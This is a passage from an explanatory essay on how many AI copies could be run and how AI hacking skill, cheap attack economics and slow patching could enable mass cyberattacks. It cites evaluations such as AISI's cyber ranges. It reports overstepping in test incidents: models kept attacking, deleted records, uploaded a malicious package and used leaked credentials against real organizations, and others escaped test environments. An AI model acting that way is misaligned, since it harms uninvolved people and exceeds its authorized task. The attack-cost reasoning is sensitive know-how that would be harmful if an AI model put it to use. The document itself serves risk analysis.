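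Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* shows how much estimates of this workforce can change. In October 2025, the group estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Together with data on ChatGPT usage, this suggested about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives about 80 million digital workers.

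However, on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so by this measure OpenAI had only 2.4 to 24 million digital workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. These estimates cover only tasks that GPT-5 could do, and it could not do everything in anyone's job.

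Counting operations also overstates the number of copies because memory can limit how many a chip can run. Each copy keeps in the chip's fast memory a record of what it has read and written, which grows with the length of the task. The chip may run out of memory, or spend most of its time moving data, while much of its capacity for arithmetic goes unused. Epoch assumed that OpenAI's chips did useful work at only 5 to 30% of their theoretical rate when running models. If chips reach 40% of that rate in training but only 10% when running models, Karnofsky's formula gives four times too many copies.

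But running a model of any given ability is getting cheaper. Emberson and Roodman, whose findings appear in Epoch's overview, found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on tests of maths, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, falling costs would offset a thousandfold increase in tokens per task in less than three years, at least for someone satisfied with the older level of performance. Computing capacity is also growing. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity to run agents may now be growing faster than raw computing capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that inference capacity had increased 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity increased 2.6-fold.

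Copies are also cheap compared with wages. At late-2025 prices, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer might cost $50 to $100. But nobody can yet buy a competent all-round employee at that price. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported tests of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. For now, a workforce of millions of copies would be excellent at some tasks and unreliable at others. It might be more useful to a criminal who needs only one of the tasks it does well than to a company.

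### What a large number of copies adds

The most obvious benefit of copies is that they can try many things at once. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 copies and over 99% for 500. Somebody still has to pick out the right answers from the hundreds of wrong ones. This is easy if a computer can check them, for instance by running a program to see whether it works, but much harder for business plans.

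In practice the attempts are not independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If 40% of problems require an idea that the model never has, a million attempts will not raise the success rate above 60%. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) calls the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell also thinks the limitation could be temporary, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, and developers may eventually make teams of AIs more varied than teams of people.

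Copies with the same weights can pool what they learn, because a developer can average the adjustments from millions of conversations and apply the result to every copy. Steinhardt, who credits the argument to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, estimated that a million copies learning at human speed would accumulate about 2,500 years of experience in a day. Human apprentices each have to learn the trade from the start. The estimate is probably generous, since a million conversations contain a lot of repetition and the method requires someone to keep training the model while people use it. An attacker with stolen weights could run copies for months without this pooled learning, though the copies could still share notes and code.

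Copies also tend to have similar goals, which should make them easier to organize than people. Trammell observes that copies, unlike human researchers, will presumably not be tempted to leave and start a competing company. But similar goals do not guarantee cooperation. Salib argued that an AI that wants *itself* to succeed may see its own copy as a rival. And if two gangs each tell a copy to rob the same bank, the copies have conflicting instructions, no matter how alike they are.

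### Steps that have to happen in order

Extra workers can't speed up work that has to happen one step at a time. Amdahl's law, a formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl's work on parallel computers inspired, gives the size of this limit. If p is the share of a job that workers can divide among themselves, and n is the number of workers, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ n]

As n grows, p ÷ n shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p). For different kinds of job, this gives:

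| Share of the job that copies can divide | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If a project would take one worker 100 hours, 10 of which have to be in sequence, a thousand copies could finish it in just over 10 hours. A million copies would save only about five more minutes. Faster copies would also shorten the sequential work, so if each copy thinks 10 times as fast, the project might take only an hour. But if five of the ten sequential hours are spent waiting for a delivery or for a person to answer an email, the copies can speed up only the other five, and the project takes about five and a half hours even with a million copies.

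Trammell gives a similar example. However many engineers join a robot factory, its productivity won't have doubled ten minutes later, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again. AI research has the same problem, since some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents an economic model with a comparable ceiling. The pace of progress depends on computing power, K, and the amount of research labour, L. If the two count equally, the model is

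pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. Set K at 1 and ρ at −0.2, and let L grow without limit. Then L^ρ shrinks to zero, and the pace approaches (½)^(−5), or 32 times the original. Forethought gives the maximum as about 30. So even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress only 30-fold in this model if they had no additional chips.

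These limits are a better argument against an intelligence explosion than against the danger from many copies. Amdahl's law limits how much sooner extra copies can finish one job, but copies with a thousand separate jobs can do them all at the same time. Trammell makes a related distinction between goods and ideas. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that discover the same thing have achieved no more than one team would. In hacking, finding a vulnerability is like research, because a second copy that finds the same flaw adds nothing. Using the flaw is more like manufacturing, because a break-in at one company doesn't make a break-in at another any less harmful. We should therefore expect large numbers of copies to add more to the damage known methods can do than to the discovery of new methods.

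### Finding work for so many copies

Karnofsky's scenario also assumes that someone can put several hundred million new workers to use within a year or so. If a trading company had a million new staff starting on Monday, its manager would need to give them job descriptions and a chain of command, and find some way to keep them from duplicating work. Simple jobs, such as watching a million cameras, can be handed out in bulk, but even a thousand office workers are hard to manage when their tasks depend on each other. Even if the copies quickly come up with excellent products, a new drug still needs trials, a new machine still needs a factory, and both may need a regulator's approval. Meanwhile, the first developer might be only months ahead of its competitors.

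Some of these problems can be worked around. Companies will have had years of practice with less capable AI, and AIs can supervise other AIs. Trammell expects AIs to be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. But he also thinks a project can use only so many researchers productively at any given time, and that raising this limit is itself a research problem. Nobody knows what the limit is for AI, and in July 2026 he wrote that the question had "barely been studied". He proposed giving larger and larger teams of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each team achieved in a fixed time. The team size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work would show how many copies a single project can use productively.

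The difficulty of absorbing new workers is a serious problem for Karnofsky's vision of an AI economy that soon rivals the human one. It matters less to an attacker, who doesn't have to invent a product, win customers or satisfy a regulator, and who can succeed even if most of the copies' work is wasted. An attack also may not need hundreds of millions of copies. If ten thousand are enough to overwhelm the people defending a country's hospitals or banks, the attacker doesn't need to be able to manage ten million.

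### Are a million copies already a superintelligence?

One might object that a million tireless workers who think ten times as fast as people are not "merely human-level", since Bostrom counts both speed and number towards superintelligence. He defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is a mind that is at least as fast as ours and vastly smarter.

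The case for calling such a system a speed superintelligence is strong at the top of Amodei's range, where a copy thinks 100 times as fast as a person and gets through a year of human thinking in less than four days. It is weak for the K3 sessions on imec's server, which ran at about the speed of human thought and often failed at things people can do.

Whether the copies form a collective superintelligence depends on what we compare them with. A million copies working around the clock at human speed supply the hours of 4.2 million full-time employees. That is twice the staff of the world's largest employer but a tiny fraction of humanity, and an organization doesn't vastly outperform another just by being twice as large. Several hundred million copies might qualify if they were well coordinated, but with poor coordination they might achieve less than a good company does.

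So the objection is partly right. At Karnofsky's numbers or Amodei's speeds, the whole system could be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense even though no single copy is. But this doesn't make it equivalent to a mind of much higher quality. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won an online game against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Another 50,000 players of the same standard would probably not have changed the result. A collective of ordinary minds works best when the task divides into parts that ordinary minds can do, and adding more of them doesn't guarantee an insight that is beyond them all. The collective would be enough for a catastrophe that involves only things skilled people already do, such as breaking into networks, but one in which AI invents weapons that no human scientist could understand would require a mind of higher quality.

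The number of human-level AI workers could go from none to millions in less than a week, even if AI abilities had improved slowly for years, as in a slow takeoff. A developer that finishes training its first human-level model will already have a large stock of chips, most of them running the previous model, and could load the new one onto them within days.

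## What human-level hacking skill can do

A million copies of an AI model are useful to an attacker only if each can do a hacker's job. Until recently, models could do small parts of that job, and a human expert had to do the rest. In 2026 the best models began to do nearly all of it on simulated networks, and some got into real networks.

### The stages of an intrusion

Most break-ins follow roughly the same course. The attacker first finds out which of the target's machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run. Then the attacker needs a way in, such as an unpatched vulnerability, an exposed password, or an employee who falls for a fake email. This usually gives access to one unimportant machine. From there, the attacker looks for passwords and careless settings that open up other machines, until they reach one that holds something worth having. Finally, the attacker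 copies the data, locks the files and demands a ransom, or shuts something down.

Some of this took little skill even before AI. Programs have scanned the internet for unpatched machines for decades, and people who could never write an exploit can use one that a specialist wrote. But few people had the skill to discover new vulnerabilities and build exploits, which requires a close understanding of a program's code. Few had the skill for the work inside the network, either. Companies arrange their networks differently, so an attacker has to explore, guess and recover from mistakes over dozens of steps, which can take an expert hours to weeks.

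In a 2025 assessment, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would matter most in finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. It also expected AI tools to lead to more attacks on unpatched systems.

### Why one discovery works against many targets

Companies arrange their networks differently, but they run much of the same software. Most web servers and all Android phones use the Linux kernel as the core of their operating system. Programmers build on libraries of ready-made code, and most Python programmers install theirs from a single public repository, PyPI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide most of the world's cloud computing.

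An attacker can therefore discover a flaw in one of these once and use it against thousands of targets. If F is the cost of discovering the flaw and building the exploit, n is the number of targets, and v is the cost of carrying out the attack on each one, then

cost per target = F ÷ n + v

Suppose finding a vulnerability takes 2,000 hours of expert work and each intrusion takes another 20. Attacking one target then takes 2,020 hours. Attacking 1,000 targets takes an average of 22 hours each, 20 of which are work inside the target's own network. Shared software has long let attackers spread the work of discovery over many victims, but it does little to reduce the work each intrusion takes, which limited how many networks a skilled gang could attack in a year.

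Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has warned of a "patch wave", The Record reports. He expects AI to uncover many hidden flaws in widely used software in quick succession, so that everyone who runs the software has to update it quickly.

An exploit for a shared program won't always work against every company that uses it. Two companies may configure the program differently, so that the exploit works on only one of them. The program's makers can also send the same patch to all its users.

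### Why cheap labour matters without new methods

An attack makes money on average if

p × G > F ÷ n + v

where p is the chance that it pays off and G is the gain if it does. Many attackers use flaws that are already public, in which case F is close to zero and v decides the matter.

Suppose a small accountancy firm could afford a ransom of $5,000. If one attack in ten ends in payment, the average gain per attack is $500. An expert who needs 20 hours for the attack and could earn $100 an hour elsewhere gives up $2,000, so the firm is fairly safe from experts even if its security is terrible.

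AI costs much less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran long attacks on a simulated company network. According to The Decoder, an attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Suppose the attacker uses GLM-5.2, and it succeeds only a fifth as often as the expert. The average gain falls to $100, but an attempt costs $46, so it now makes sense to attack the accountancy firm. The AI doesn't have to be as good as the expert for this to happen. (The attacker still has to negotiate with victims and launder the money, so the number of attacks won't rise as quickly as the cost of a break-in falls.)

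Attackers also had plenty of old weaknesses to use. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that even state-linked hackers often relied on flaws that already had a patch. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says the danger is growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and use long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. Similarly, the NCSC says in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will probably not change what attackers want, but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them attack more targets.

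### Tests on simulated networks

AISI has measured hacking skill since 2023. Its simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level exercises in early 2024 and half by 2025. At expert level, no model could complete any exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

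These exercises test one skill at a time. To test whether a model can combine them, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must work through alone. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

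Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and more importantly, The Last Ones was an easy target. AISI had deliberately left a weak route through the network. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

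The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. It follows many standard defensive practices, and this time AISI planted no route. AISI expected the range to stay difficult for a good while, but two models solved it the first time they were tested, as the institute reported on 1 December in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs here come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

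| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost works out to about $11 an hour, far below a security expert's wage. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It succeeded twelve times in a row, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would do the same about one time in twenty. Even 78% would be very high for a network where nobody had planted a way through.

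AISI was most struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to navigate but there were also fewer ways in. A setup mistake by AISI also gave the models more access at the start than it intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The test is therefore good evidence about the work inside a network, but much weaker evidence about getting in from outside. The five months that some news stories compared with the model's five hours were the time AISI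 spent building the network, not trying to break into it.

AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. This matters for predicting what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but not for judging how skilled the model is. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its risk scale, in the system card describing the model's abilities and risks. AISI considers the rating justified.

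The missing defenders might make a big difference. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and reported its scores by skill in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. But it scored 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), barely above the older model's 51%, and a range without a security team doesn't measure evasion. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was a hardened network by ordinary standards, so "hardened" probably means different things in the two tests.

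### How fast the skill is growing

AISI also tracks a "time horizon", the length of hacking task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon for 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier, its estimate of the doubling time was 8 months, or a little under threefold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted.

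The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, argued in June 2026 that there had been no sudden jump. It cited a software engineering test on which researchers had correctly forecast a rise from about 60% to 87% over a year. But steady progress in repairing software doesn't rule out a jump in attacking it, and the Forum wrote before anyone had attempted the Zero Energy range. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed that range every time, though AISI thinks more time or better prompting might have helped. A few months later, its successors succeeded in every run they completed.

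For criminals, progress in open-weight models may matter more, because nobody can withdraw them and users can remove their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best of them trailed the leading closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. It cautioned that the estimate did not show whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps.

### Previously unknown flaws

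Discovering unknown flaws is different from breaking into a network with known techniques. Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. If most of them are in widely used software, each could affect a very large number of organizations.

People are also fixing more vulnerabilities. Horne said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The British government used AI to search its own networks, in an initiative called Project DROMOS, and found hundreds of potential problems, some critical.

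The evidence is mixed on how well AI models can turn vulnerabilities into exploits. ExploitBench tests whether a model can develop a complete exploit when given a vulnerability, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reports on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 100%. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model scored only 39.0% on a version of the test that used vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym.

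The gap may exist because the model had read about the older flaws during training, or because the newer flaws were harder to exploit. Either way, the 39% success rate on newer flaws matters more to an attacker, because fewer people have patched them. If a thousand serious flaws became public in a month and the same rate applied, one model could build working exploits for 390 of them.

### Break-ins during tests

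AI models have also attacked real organizations by accident. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations during tests. It added a fourth incident in September, and it analysed the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions described a fictional target and said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

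Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognized the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties and stopped when it realized they were real. Its decision to stop may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

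Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, creating a PyPI account and uploading a malicious package that 15 systems installed. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database. The model reached the 15 systems without choosing them in advance, because they all drew software from the same place. This is a small-scale example of the danger of shared software.

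Anthropic blames two faults in the models' behaviour. The models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they recklessly kept trying to complete the task when doing so could cause harm. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no sign that the models were coordinating with others, pursuing their own goals or hiding what they had done. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

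In these incidents, an AI attacked strangers because it was too determined to finish an exercise. They don't quite fit either of the usual stories, in which a criminal uses an obedient AI or an AI pursues its own goals. So the premise that someone or something will try an attack doesn't require malice from people or machines, though an attack caused by this kind of carelessness is much less likely to be aimed at maximum destruction.

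Other developers had similar accidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of these cases the models used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials.

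AISI also had an incident, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose in that case. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI says that its agents took "sustained action against real people" beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened its controls.

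The accidents help fill a gap in the test results because the victims were real organizations with real users. They show that a single copy, with no human guiding it, can get into real systems. They are less informative about well-defended targets, since the models mostly exploited basic weaknesses. It is also hard to say how often such attacks would succeed, because developers disclosed the successes but not every failed attempt. Anthropic did not discover the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January, until August.

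### Criminals and states with AI agents

Deliberate attacks with AI began earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected and disrupted a spying operation that had misused its models. For most of 2026, though, officials saw people finding and patching far more flaws, but no comparable increase in attacks. Martin reported this in September, and the NCSC's position was much the same in early November.

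On 24 November, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) outlines how these attacks work. Attackers take software that security professionals built to test their clients' networks and connect it to a cheap open-weight model, or to a commercial model through illegally resold access. The resulting agents search exhaustively, work faster than people, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run.

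They used only known weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks. The agents also produce a lot of conspicuous activity, which makes them easy to detect, though future versions may be harder to detect. This is close to what we would expect from the accountancy example, since the methods stayed the same but the attacks took so little effort that attackers could try them everywhere.

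The attacks have done real but limited harm. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some temporarily disabled services and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use. The most prominent victim was the European Commission, which attackers compromised in October, reportedly with a tool called Artex. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. According to the NCSC, organizations in several sectors have reported attacks by such agents.

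### Strong skill, limited damage so far

AI can now have strong hacking skill, as the argument assumes. The best models can do work that would take skilled people days inside a hardened network, and several models have broken into real organizations without help. They are still not human-level at everything, which supports Sotala's point that a system needs only the abilities required to do the damage. We don't yet know how well they would do against a competent security team that is looking for them.

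The damage so far consists of stolen and deleted data, interrupted services and compromised networks, which is far short of ten million deaths. But most of the autumn's attackers were not using the most skilled models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and if open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind, they will match it between about March and June 2027. The limited damage of 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what attackers could do later.

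Much of the danger would come from the number of attacks. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 break-ins into networks like Zero Energy. Real networks are often larger, and many have people defending them. Even if defenders stopped nine attacks out of ten, the attacker would still get into nearly 600 organizations.

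## Whether defenders can respond in time

Break-ins at 600 organizations do little harm if most victims notice within minutes and can quickly undo the damage. So the argument also needs its fourth premise, that exploitation can run faster than people can respond. Simple programs without AI did this more than twenty years ago. AI mainly lets attackers strike sooner after a flaw becomes known, and it also gives defenders new tools.

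### The exposure window

A computer's *exposure window* is the time from when a working exploit exists until the computer is patched. Suppose a software company releases a patch, attackers immediately start building an exploit, and a hospital takes ten days to install the patch. If the attackers need three weeks, the hospital finishes eleven days before the exploit is ready. If they need six hours, the hospital is exposed for nine days and eighteen hours, even though its staff worked just as fast.

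The harm from an attack also depends on the response, which means noticing the attack, deciding what to do, repairing the flaw and recovering what was lost. Software can flag unusual activity in seconds, but people usually have to sort the real attacks from the false alarms. People are needed most for deciding what to do, because disconnecting a hospital's records system, for example, can itself hurt patients, and someone has to answer for that choice. AI can do much of the work of writing and testing a patch. Recovery means restoring data from backups, replacing stolen passwords and making sure the attacker has gone. Some of it is physical, such as replacing machines that no longer start.

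If noticing takes an hour, deciding two days, repairing five days and recovering three, the whole response takes about ten days. An AI that noticed and repaired everything instantly would only cut this to five days.

### Worms that outran people

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another by itself. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one onto the early internet. It kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too overloaded to do other work. By the usual estimate it reached about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. Programmers at several universities had fixes within about a day. A friend of Morris's had posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that few people got it in time.

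SQL Slammer, which began to spread early on Saturday 25 January 2003, was much faster. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software and infected at least 75,000 machines, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, describe. At first, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. If a worm starts on one machine and keeps doubling, then

time to reach N machines ≈ doubling time × log₂(N)

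Reaching 75,000 machines takes about 16.2 doublings, or 2 minutes and 18 seconds at 8.5 seconds each. The real worm was somewhat slower. It took about three minutes to reach its full scanning rate of more than 55 million addresses a second, and it infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

The formula overestimates the worm's speed because it assumes the doubling never slows down. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides, gives the 8.5-second doubling time only for roughly the first 40 seconds. Later, more and more of the worm's attempts hit machines that already had it. In the standard model, this effect would have delayed the 90% mark by only about half a minute. Congestion mattered more, because the infected machines sent so much traffic that they slowed one another down.

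An earlier worm, Code Red, infected more than 359,000 machines on 19 July 2001, with a doubling time of 37 minutes. The formula gives about 11 hours for that many machines, which is long enough for people to hear about a worm and respond. Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, whereas Slammer fit in a single packet of data and didn't have to wait.

Within an hour, many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic. They could do this without much harm because the worm used a channel that few important services needed. If it had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, the blocking might have done more damage than the worm. But even this nearly ideal response did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was infected before the blocking began. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could stop worms this fast.

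Slammer carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything, and its author made mistakes in the code that picked new targets. Its traffic alone still caused cancelled flights, cash machine failures and data entry problems at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped scanning after ten minutes and stayed hidden. People might then have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

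However, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier. Nobody could have responded within ten minutes, but the owners of those 75,000 machines could have prevented the infection by installing the patch. Slammer is strong evidence that software can spread faster than people can react, and also evidence that much of the danger comes from slow maintenance.

An AI agent breaking into networks one at a time is far slower than Slammer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on AISI's hardest simulated network was 15.4 hours. At that speed, 10,000 copies would need about five days to get through 75,000 similar networks. But an agent can try something else when an attack fails, while Slammer could only use one flaw in one way. The two kinds of attack can also be combined. An AI can build an exploit for a widespread flaw, and an ordinary program can then spread it. Such programs can spread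 quickly without AI, but AI can make exploits much more common and available much sooner.

### From weeks to hours

Defenders have long relied on exploits taking time to build. Researchers who find a serious flaw customarily tell the software's maker first and often wait up to 90 days before making it public. Even then, attackers have usually needed considerable time to turn a theoretical weakness into a working attack on a particular organization. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, warns in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that these delays are shrinking from weeks to hours.

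A patch reveals where the flaw was. People could always study patches to find flaws, but according to the ESRB, current models can do this consistently and very quickly. The board says that models can reportedly turn a known flaw into a working attack in well under a day. A bank may then be unable to protect itself in time, because it needs longer to test and install the patch than attackers need to work out what the patch fixes.

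The ESRB's figures describe what models can reportedly do, not how quickly attackers strike in practice. They also probably don't apply to every flaw. GPT-6 Astra built working exploits for only 39% of a test set of recent vulnerabilities, so many patches may not lead to an exploit even when a strong model studies them. But defenders can't tell in advance which ones will, so they may have to treat most serious patches as urgent.

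Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, show how long people can take to respond. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that security researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit them and they went unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security startup Calif used AI to develop working exploits. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in finding the problem.

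In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) reports the PHP Foundation's explanation for the delay. The security team decides by consensus, and every option for fixing one of the flaws had drawbacks. One might stop existing websites from working, another might create a new way to crash them, and a third would require changes to many third-party add-ons. Only a few programmers understood that part of PHP well enough to fix it, and they had other work. Progress stalled and restarted over months. The flaws drew serious attention in August, and the patch came out on 21 October.

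More programmers or faster AI would have helped with some of this, but the team was also afraid, with good reason, of making the wrong choice for millions of websites. An AI could have written all three versions of the fix in an afternoon, but someone would still have had to choose which users to inconvenience.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day the patch became public. Taking a site offline protects it until the patch is installed, but people can't use it in the meantime. By the end of October, Whittaker reported that mass hacking had largely not happened. This is one case, with unusually prominent warnings, and a flaw in a less famous program might not get the same attention.

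### What a rushed repair can break

Patches sometimes break working software. If each hurried patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, a company that installs 50 a year has a 64% chance of at least one outage. If careful testing cut the risk to 0.2% per patch, the chance over the year would fall to about 10%. The company would be right to take the time to test carefully if attackers needed weeks to build an exploit, but probably wrong if they needed only hours.

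The ESRB cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024 as an example of what a bad update can do. In that incident, which involved no attacker, a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world. By some estimates it cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

Companies normally rank flaws and patch the most dangerous first. The ESRB expects this ranking to become a bottleneck, because staff have to assess each flaw separately for each system it affects. If companies learn of hundreds of critical flaws in a month, lesser ones may wait a long time, and an attacker may be able to combine several of them into a serious flaw. Companies also risk disruption when they respond to intrusions quickly. An automatic system can cut off a suspected attacker at once, but if it is wrong, it may shut down a payment service needlessly.

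*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a run of outages in November 2026 that made many people suspect an attack. On 11 November, Microsoft's email and workplace services failed worldwide. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. On 17 November, Apple's app and music services went down, as did an internal network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information.

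The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them. Someone breached an unclassified CIA system in the same month, but that was a separate incident.

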